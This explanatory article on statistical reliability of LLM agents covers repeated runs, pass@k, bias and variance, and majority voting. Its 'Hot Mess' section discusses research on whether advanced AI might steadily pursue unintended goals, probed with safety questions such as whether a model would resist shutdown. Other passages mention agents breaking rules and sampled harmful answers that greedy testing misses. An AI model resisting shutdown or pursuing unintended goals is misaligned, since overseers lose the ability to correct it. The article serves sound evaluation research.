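In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent approves a refund on three of five identical requests. With $p$ at 0.6, the consistency is only 0.04. Two runs agree 52% of the time, so two customers in the same situation could easily get different decisions.

### Two systems that both score 80%

Suppose two systems, one steady and one variable, attempt the same ten tasks. The steady system always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. The variable system solves each task with probability 0.8.

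| | Steady system | Variable system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@4 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| pass^4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The steady system's results don't change with further attempts, so both of its four-attempt scores stay at eight tasks out of ten. For the variable system, the chance that all four attempts fail is $0.2^4$, or 0.0016, and the chance that all four succeed is $0.8^4$, or 0.41.

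Which system is better depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests could run the variable system four times, keep a program that passes, and solve almost every task. A company that lets an agent issue refunds without review can't do this. If it gave the variable system four identical cases, at least one would go wrong 59% of the time. The steady system would suit the company better, provided the company identified the two tasks the system can't do and gave them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about two models with equal accuracy, noting that if a model fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, developers can debug those tasks and put guardrails around them.

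The average can't replace results on individual tasks. Raising the 80% average to the fourth power gives 0.41 for both systems, which is badly wrong for the steady one. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore calculates each measure separately for every task and then averages the results.

### Twenty attempts at each task

Real systems fall between the two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. The model changes records in a database while talking to a simulated customer, who reveals some facts only when asked. Software then checks whether the model made the right changes and no others. Every attempt starts from the same database.

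Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. With a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about three tasks in 10,000 on all 20. Its success rate must therefore have differed greatly between tasks, and much of its average came from tasks it solved every time, like the steady system's eight.

Qwen3.8-27B was closer to the variable system. It succeeded on 51.7% of attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. On more than three quarters of the tasks, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Some of this variation may have come from the simulated customer, whose replies could also differ between attempts.

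These measures can also show what kind of improvement a change has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The success rate on a single attempt rose by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points in all five areas of business. But with five attempts, the difference between the versions was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that the training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. However, the original version already solved nearly 90% of the tasks within 20 attempts, so pass@20 had little room to improve.

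### Estimating from a limited number of runs

Nobody knows $p$ exactly. A tester sees $c$ successes in $n$ runs and has to estimate everything from those. The standard estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. For pass^k, the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. For pass@k, it gives the share that contain at least one.

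These estimates are right on average, but one set of runs can be misleading when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on eight of ten runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, because any choice of eight includes a success. *AgentWorld* describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is $0.8^8$, or 17%. One more success in the ten runs would have raised the estimate from 2.2% to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%.

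Putting the observed success rate into $p^k$ gives estimates that vary less, but Milletarì and Kundu show that they are too high on average. If the true rate is 80% and many testers each do ten runs, their estimates of pass^8 will average about 29%, while the true value is 17%. Neither formula can make up for too few runs.

Both formulas also assume that the runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels the wrong booking on the first attempt and nobody restores it, the second attempt is a different task. Runs can also share a cause of failure, such as an hour-long search outage. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k often differs from $p^k$ for such reasons.

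The same caution applies to several agents that check each other's work. If two agents each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task only 1% of the time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail.

### How many runs are enough

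Five successes in five runs may look convincing. But a system that fails 45% of the time still has a $0.55^5$ chance, or about 5%, of succeeding five times in a row. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 45%. In general, after $n$ runs without a failure, the highest failure rate $q$ that remains plausible at this level satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

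The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Runs, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

To show that a system fails on a particular question less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successful runs in a row. If one run fails, the number rises to about 470. The usual formula for a standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, doesn't work when every run has succeeded, because it gives an uncertainty of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that seeing only successes or only failures doesn't prove that the success rate is 100% or zero.

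The formula is more useful for a question with mixed results. With a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points after five runs, 9 after 20 and 4 after 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Even with 20 runs, many apparent changes on individual tasks may be noise. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks and fell on 126. Only 164 of these 417 changes were large enough for an approximate 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. On any one of the other tasks, a developer couldn't tell whether the training had affected performance.

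### Repeating, rephrasing and asking something else

A tester who can make 400 requests could measure different things by asking 20 questions 20 times each, asking each of 20 questions in 20 different wordings, or asking 400 different questions once each.

Asking a question repeatedly in the same words estimates $p$ for that question in that wording. It shows how much the results vary when the user changes nothing, whatever causes the variation.

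Rephrasing a question shows whether the model's success depends on the wording. If a deterministic model answers correctly for three of five equally common wordings, repeating any one wording gives a consistency of 1, but users who choose their own words get the right answer only 60% of the time. The tester also has to repeat each wording to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation.

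Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of wording by dividing accuracy on rephrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, with 1 as the maximum. A language model rephrased the tasks in the style of hurried users. It turned a formal question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower into "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Most coped well with simulated tool failures, so some agents were better at recovering from a broken search service than at understanding an unusual phrasing. Rephrasing can also remove a detail that matters, and then part of the drop in accuracy is due to the missing detail.

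Asking different questions gives an estimate of how often the system succeeds across a subject, but the estimate depends on the mix of questions. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. Its average is 35% if three quarters of the requests are for the harder task and 50% if the requests are split equally. If a test's mix of questions differs from what users ask, repeating the questions more times won't correct the estimate.

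For estimating an average, new questions are also usually worth more than repetitions. Suppose a tester draws $M$ questions at random from a large pool and asks each one $N$ times. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between questions and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average variance of a single result on one question. Repetition shrinks only the second term. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\tau^2$ is 1/12 and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is 1/6, which gives the following standard errors for 400 requests.

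| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 questions, 20 runs each | 6.8 percentage points |
| 100 questions, 4 runs each | 3.5 percentage points |
| 400 questions, 1 run each | 2.5 percentage points |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 20 questions would reduce the standard error only to 6.5 points. A tester who treats 400 results on 20 questions as 400 independent results will be far too confident. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 7.3.

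Asking 400 separate questions gives the best estimate of the average, but the tester has to ask at least some questions more than once to distinguish the steady system from the variable one. If only those 20 questions matter, as they might for a company with 20 standard procedures, repetition is also the right way to estimate the average.

### Fifteen agents over two years

Rabanser and colleagues used repeated runs to examine whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that may require web searches, files or calculations and end in a short answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service.

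Twelve metrics covered four aspects of reliability. Four measured consistency, including whether an agent took similar steps and used similar amounts of time and money on each run. Three measured robustness, which is how well the agent maintained its accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tools fail. Another three compared the agent's stated confidence with its results. The last two measured safety, which is how often the agent broke rules and how serious the violations were. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

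Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. Confidence scores improved more clearly, and those of recent models were closer on average to their true success rates. On GAIA, however, the scores didn't become noticeably more useful for identifying which tasks a model had got wrong.

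Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. Another possible explanation, which follows from the formula, is that a weak model can get a high score by failing nearly every time. If a system's average accuracy is $a$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.64 at 10% accuracy and zero at 50%. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but they acknowledge this effect when discussing why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. Showing that small models are steadier would require comparing them with large models of similar accuracy.

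Five runs per task also distort the score in a predictable way. Chance makes a few runs agree more often than they would in the long term. If the true consistency is $C$, five runs give an average of

$$C + \frac{1-C}{5} = 0.8\,C + 0.2$$

A system that succeeds on every task half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0. This makes all the models look more consistent than they are and shrinks the differences between them, but on average it doesn't change their order. (An earlier preprint of the paper contained a mistake in the consistency calculation, which the final version corrects.)

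Small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. If a model always solves 80% of such tasks and never solves the rest, its average on 26 of them has a standard error of about 8 points. The overall trend across 15 models is stronger evidence than any one comparison, but it covers only two benchmarks and one way of running the agents on each.

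The study can't show how much of the inconsistency came from the hardware. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to rule out sampling as a source of variation. But they couldn't set it for reasoning models, which ran with the providers' default settings, so the variation in those models may include ordinary sampling as well as the effects of rounding and server load. Agents working on GAIA also had access to the live web, where pages and search results can change between runs. On τ-bench, the simulated customer's replies could differ too.

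### What a single deterministic run can miss

Many testers run a benchmark once at temperature zero. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that this hides failures. Their clearest case concerns safety. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability $q$, but its greedy answer is harmless. The tester records no risk. In use, someone who can draw $k$ answers will see at least one harmful answer with probability

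$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If the probability $q$ that a single draw is harmful is 1%, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 16 independent draws is $1 - (1 - q)^{16}$, or about 15%. This is the formula for pass@k, with harm in place of success. It also applies to ordinary errors, such as when a model that favours "Canberra" as the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" only when its answers are sampled.

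Testing with greedy decoding can also understate a model's ability, since the model may get a problem wrong that it gets right in some of its sampled answers. To measure this, Joshi and colleagues compare greedy accuracy with the share of problems on which at least one of 16 sampled answers is right. The comparison favours sampling because it allows 16 attempts instead of one. It shows that the model can produce the right answer, but that doesn't help a user who can't tell which of the 16 is correct.

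The probability calculation is sound, but Joshi and colleagues describe the figures in their summary tables on reasoning and safety as simulated. The tables therefore can't show how large the hidden failure rate is in real models. The argument also assumes that users receive sampled answers. If a company serves only greedy answers, sampling at temperature 1 would measure failures its users never see. Rephrasing the prompts would then be a better test of what the single greedy run missed.

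Joshi and colleagues present their argument as a reply to Thinking Machines Lab, whose batch-invariant kernels make a server's output repeatable. But those kernels make the arithmetic repeatable and don't require greedy decoding. A tester could use them to draw 100 answers with 100 recorded random seeds, count the failures, and later replay any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues recommend fixed seeds and a fixed number of samples for evaluation, but they oppose treating one fixed answer as a full description of the model.

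Joshi and colleagues also accept that some work needs bit-for-bit repeatability. They mention regression tests, which check whether a change to a program has broken something that used to work, and forensic analysis and scientific audits that have to replay past behaviour exactly.

An auditor in finance might want both good records and exact replay. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file of evidence for each agent that a financial institution uses. The file must let others reconstruct the tested runs from sources and logs, and an update to the model can void its claims. Logs can show what a bank's system decided and what information it had, but an auditor who suspects that an applicant's age led to a refusal also has to rerun the system. Exact replay can settle that one case, but to find out how often age affects decisions,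 the auditor would need many applications, however repeatable the system is.

### Consistently wrong

Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ leaves $(2p-1)^2$ unchanged, so a system that never succeeds scores 1 for outcome consistency, the same as a system that never fails. For example, a model that says on every run that Sydney is the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent.

A model can also get a high score while giving different answers. If it names Sydney, Melbourne and Perth on three runs, it has failed three times and again scores 1. Finding out whether an error is stable requires comparing the answers themselves, as Tan and colleagues did with their 16 answers to each question.

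Repetition also can't reveal a mistake in the answer key. If the key lists refusing a refund as the correct answer when the airline's policy allows one, an agent that correctly approves the refund every time will appear to fail every time. Its consistency will still be 1, but its measured accuracy on that task will be zero instead of 100%. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose significantly across the models, but consistency didn't reliably improve.

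## How much of the error disappears when the question is asked again

To judge how much of a model's error comes from variation, we need to separate the part that repeats on every run from the part that changes between runs. Statisticians call these bias and variance. They usually calculate them across many models trained for the same task, but the same calculation works for one trained model that answers the same question many times.

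### Splitting the error in two

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and $p$ is the chance that a run is right. The target is 1, so the squared error is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average squared error is therefore $1-p$.

The model's average score is $p$, which falls short of the target by $1-p$. Squaring this gap gives the squared bias, $(1-p)^2$. The variance is the average squared distance between a single score and the model's own average. A right answer lies $1-p$ above the average and occurs with probability $p$, while a wrong answer lies $p$ below it and occurs with probability $1-p$, so the variance is

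$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The two parts add up to the whole error:

$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

On a single question, the variance divided by the error is $p$, so the share of the error that comes from variance equals the model's success rate.

| Success rate $p$ | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error | Success rate of a majority vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
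| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | 0.009 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 40% | 0.32 |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 73% | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.991 |

A model that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 90% of the time have the same variance, 0.09. But variance is 10% of the weaker model's error and 90% of the stronger model's. On this measure, a better model can look more random because it makes fewer errors.

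The variance share is more informative when two systems are equally accurate. Of the two systems that score 80%, the steady one has no variance, so all its error is bias. Variance makes up 80% of the variable one's error.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong also ignores which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose a question has four options and the model is right on 10% of runs. If every wrong run picks the same option, variance is 10% of the error. If the wrong runs are spread evenly over the other three options, variance is 40% of the error under a version of the formula that scores each option separately.

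### Averaging and voting

Someone with several answers to the same question can average them or take a vote. Averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias alone, so the error becomes

$$(1-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{E}$$

Averaging 32 answers instead of using one reduces the squared error from 0.10 to 0.013 when the success rate is 90%, but only from 0.90 to 0.81 when it is 10%.

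An average of "Canberra" and "Sydney" is no use to a person who needs one capital, so in practice people usually take the most common answer. If there is only one possible wrong answer, a vote of five raises a success rate of 90% to 99.1%, but lowers one of 40% to 32%. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about committees. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a limit on how often the majority of $n$ independent votes can be wrong when $p$ is above one half:

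$$e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

At a success rate of 60%, the chance that the majority answer is wrong is at most 13% with 101 votes and 0.004% with 501. At a success rate of 40%, these are the upper limits on the chance that the majority answer is right.

The variance share therefore doesn't measure how much error a vote would remove. At a success rate of 90%, variance is 90% of the error, but a large enough vote removes nearly all of the error. At 40%, variance is 40% of the error, and voting increases the error.

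With several possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the condition as a margin. If $\kappa$ is the share of the wrong answers that fall on the most common one, the margin is

$$\Delta = p - \kappa(1-p)$$

A large vote succeeds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. At a success rate of 40%, the margin is −0.2 if all the wrong answers agree, but +0.2 if they are split evenly among three options. Further runs of the same model don't change $p$ or $\kappa$, so they can't make a negative margin positive.

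Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can reduce accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems and found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because a few problems gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points.

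*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined how voting among five answers goes wrong in two other small models. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two votes. Often the right answer was among the five but lost. Storing the models' numbers in four bits made the answers scatter more, and in one model the winner's average share of the vote fell from 42% to 35%. A coarser number format can therefore make voting less useful, as well as change individual answers.

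### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used bias and variance to ask how advanced AI systems are likely to fail. One possibility is that a system steadily pursues a goal that nobody intended. Another is that it behaves like a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no consistent goal. They treat bias as a sign of the first kind of failure and variance as a sign of the second. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error over a set of questions that comes from variance:

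$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the model's errors are the same on every run, and a value of 1 means they are all inconsistent. Most of the results use a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one, but the reported patterns are similar with both.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and added Gemma 3 and Llama 3 when studying model size. For the language models, they collected at least 30 answers to each question. What varied between answers depended on the task.

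| Task | What counts as error | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), both multiple choice | Choosing wrong options or giving them probability | Sampling, and the example questions in the prompt |
| SWE-bench, repairs to real software | Tests that the repaired program fails | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Multiple-choice safety questions, such as whether the model would resist shutdown | Departures from the answer labelled as safe | Repeated runs |
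| The same safety questions without options | None, only differences between the answers | Repeated runs |
| Small models imitating a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curve | Distance from the lowest point | The starting position |

Some of this variation isn't nondeterminism in the sense of the same input giving different outputs. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten sets of example questions with three runs each, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt. The small models in the last row used greedy decoding, so their variance didn't come from sampling.

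When Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting where they could measure it. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. But for the multiple-choice safety questions, they showed only the sets with a noticeable trend.

Long reasoning often means a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. When they split these by median length, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in all the models except Sonnet 4.

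Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew, it fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the results were noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. Among the small models imitating a search, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

The last experiment tested averaging, which the paper calls ensembling. It collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same, as the formula predicts for independent answers. The paper notes that averaging is often impractical for agents, because their actions may be impossible to undo.

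### Is a variable error an incoherent one?

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherence." In ordinary English, an incoherent system is confused or works against itself, but the paper calls a model incoherent when variance makes up most of its error, however small that error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, and RobertM sees no reason why it couldn't pursue harmful goals coherently. By the same definition, a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

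RobertM also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability, not only from a wrong goal. The small models imitating a search missed the lowest point because they were poor at the task, not because they had a different goal. Similarly, a model that outputs the wrong fact "Sydney" on every run has a large bias, but this doesn't show that it has any goal that "Sydney" serves.

One of the researchers replied that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract had "incoherence". In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

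However, they kept the central argument, and wrote in the revised post that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. They also replied that AI companies work hard to reduce the number of errors but do little to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. This is a reasonable defence of measuring this division, but a wrong answer that changes when the question is asked again still isn't evidence about goals.

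#### Model size

RobertM calls the paper's statement about larger models "technically true" but thinks the results tend to suggest the opposite. Gemma 3, for example, became less incoherent with size on four of the five groups of questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem with comparing models of different accuracy. The researchers made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the Hot Mess study's code. The last column below gives the variance share under squared error for comparison.

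| Right answers | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence in the study's code | Variance share under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

When the right answer is the most common one, the logarithmic measure counts nearly all the error as variance, no matter how rare the errors are. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets the highest possible score for incoherence. This applies to the tests in which a model picked a single letter, including the comparisons of model size. In their main tests, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models gave a probability for each option instead.

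Graham and colleagues then measured the original data in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagreed and how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. This is consistent with the finding that, in some cases, larger models' remaining errors were more likely to count as variance. If a model's success rate on a question rises from 60% to 90%, for example, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09 while the variance share rises from 60% to 90%.

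#### Reasoning length

The finding about reasoning length is harder to explain this way, since accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. On any single question, a lower success rate means a lower variance share under squared error. Across a group of questions, though, the share can rise as accuracy falls. If a model always gets nine easy questions right and always gets a tenth wrong, its variance share is zero. If it gets each of ten hard questions right half the time, the share is 50%. So the rise could reflect a difference between easy and hard questions rather than an effect of the reasoning itself.

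Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes much of this problem, but not all of it. Some questions may allow a short plausible argument for only one option and longer plausible arguments for several. Longer attempts at those questions would then produce more varied answers because of the question itself, whichever model answered it. RobertM doesn't object to this part of the study and accepts in the post that the paper could have honestly reported a link with task length. The link is well supported, but the experiments don't establish that longer reasoning causes the variation.

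#### Different failures under one name

Error-incoherence also combines failures that may need different remedies. A coding agent might read an important warning and lose track of it thousands of words later. It might never look for the warning, although one search would have found it. Or it might consider the warning and still choose badly. An agent that never looks for warnings could fail on every run, which would count as bias, while one that loses track of them might fail only on some runs.

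Researchers could tell these cases apart by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by prompting the agent to look for more information. If repeating the warning prevented the failure, the agent had probably lost track of it. The Hot Mess study didn't include such a test, so its variance figures can't show which cause is most common.

### When the wrong answers agree

The models in the Hot Mess study date from 2025 or earlier. Graham and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, by asking each of 175 questions 20 times. They chose questions with one clear reading and an obvious or important answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model sorted the 20 answers to each question into groups that contradicted one another. Across 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the answers to a question amounted to 1.06 different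 positions on average. This suggests that recent models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions, but it doesn't show how often they are right.

On harder questions, agreement among repeated answers can be a poor guide to correctness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which 53 students on a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the tests, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all the tests, so about 71% of the wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement. The course hadn't recorded the exact model versions, but a smaller test with a fixed version gave a similar result.

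Repeated answers are more likely to agree on multiple-choice questions, since a model can favour an option's position as well as its content. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when Ding shuffled the options. Some answers that stay the same when the question is repeated exactly would therefore change if the options came in a different order. On AIME, a mathematics competition where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed much less, even though they were wrong more often.

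Althoubi also found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model wrote out its reasoning. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning, using eight answers per question on five tests. The chance of a match was higher with reasoning for both models on all five tests. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51%. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

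This need not contradict Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with more variable errors. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. They also found that larger reasoning budgets usually made errors slightly less variable. The measures differed too, since Althoubi looked only at whether wrong answers matched each other.

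Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which more than half the answers were wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Althoubi found that this drop roughly cancelled the effect of more concentrated errors, so on the mathematics set, voting recovered about the same share of errors with or without reasoning.

Shen and Yao found the same concentration in votes among 20 answers. When the vote was wrong, the wrong answers were often the same option, and more so in larger models and in models built for reasoning. Shen and Yao also asked models to answer immediately and then to reason through the question. Depending on the model and test, 26% to 62% of the initially wrong answers did not change after the reasoning.

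Having the model choose between its own answers didn't help much either. When Qwen3-8B changed its answer during its reasoning, it chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. On one test, it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

### What share nondeterminism could cover

The most direct test is to take a vote among several answers to the same question and count how many errors disappear. The table gives the net reduction in the error rate when a vote replaces a single answer, so questions on which voting did worse offset some of the gains.

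| Test | Models | Share of errors that voting removed |
|---|---|---|
| 198 hard science problems | Small Qwen model | 4% |
| 198 hard science problems | Small Llama model | 6% |
| 500 mathematics problems, eight answers each | With or without reasoning | 25% |
| Althoubi's four other tests, eight answers each | With reasoning | 16% |
| Althoubi's four other tests, eight answers each | Without reasoning | 9% |

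These figures understate how often the model can produce the right answer, because it sometimes does so in only a minority of its attempts. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) collected 16 answers from each of three models to each of 150 questions. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one answer was right in 87.7%. In 57% of the cases where the majority was wrong, none of the 16 answers was right, so no method of choosing among them could have corrected the error.

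Agents that carry out longer tasks show more variation. Li, Ko and colleagues' figures for business tasks imply that about 78% of Qwen3.8-27B's failures were on tasks that it also solved at least once. The share of error due to variation is lower when measured by squared error, because a task that the model fails on most runs counts mainly as bias. Only tasks that the model solved on some runs but not others contribute variance, and they contribute most if they all have the same success rate. Variance can therefore account for at most about 41% of Qwen3.8-27B's squared error and 36% of Claude Opus 5's.

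A model that fails on one attempt is also more likely to fail on a similar task. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the documents for each question about a mortgage application. Depending on the model, an error on the second version was 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely after an error on the first as after a success. The ratio for GPT-5.5 was 6.8. *MortarBench* treats a ratio of 1 as pure chance and higher ratios as a sign of consistent false beliefs. But differences in difficulty between questions can also raise the ratio. If half the questions are so easy that a model always gets them right, and it has a random 50% chance of getting each version of the others right, the ratio is exactly 3.

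If "nondeterminism" means errors that a vote removes, it could cover between about a twentieth and a quarter of the errors on science and mathematics questions. On the business tasks, it could cover more than three quarters of Qwen3.8-27B's failures if it means failures on tasks that the model sometimes gets right, but no more than about two fifths if it means variance. It covers none of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found on factual questions, where all 16 answers agreed.

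## Experiments on whether a model holds the fact it gets wrong

When a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times in a row, it may have no better answer stored, or it may have the right one stored and fail to produce it. A person's error is a slip or a lapse only if the person had the right answer but didn't produce it, so before we call a model's error either one, we need evidence that the right answer was available to the model.

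A wrong answer can't show that the model holds the correct fact, so researchers look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the model's replies to other versions of the question or in its internal calculations. They usually call what they find "knowledge", though whether that term is accurate is a separate question.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated wrong answers given in ignorance from wrong answers given despite knowledge. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the right answer if all six replies contained it and as ignorant of it if none did, and they excluded the remaining questions.

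They then asked the questions from the second group again with different text around them. The mildest change was an instruction to give factual and precise answers. Another added a story, containing typos, about two students who only need to pass a test. The harshest added three wrong answers to other questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

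Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Even the instruction to be factual produced errors on 4% to 12% of the questions. The Greenland error came from the change in prompt rather than from random sampling, because the model used greedy decoding for both the right and the wrong answer.

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the same remedy works on both kinds of error. They took 500 errors of each kind and added another request for factual answers at the start of the prompt. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only about 1% to 3% of those made in ignorance. The request was almost identical to the instruction that had caused some of the errors, and other wordings worked just as well, so its content probably mattered little. More likely, any change to the prompt gives the model another chance to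 answer, which helps with questions it usually gets right but rarely with those it failed all six times.

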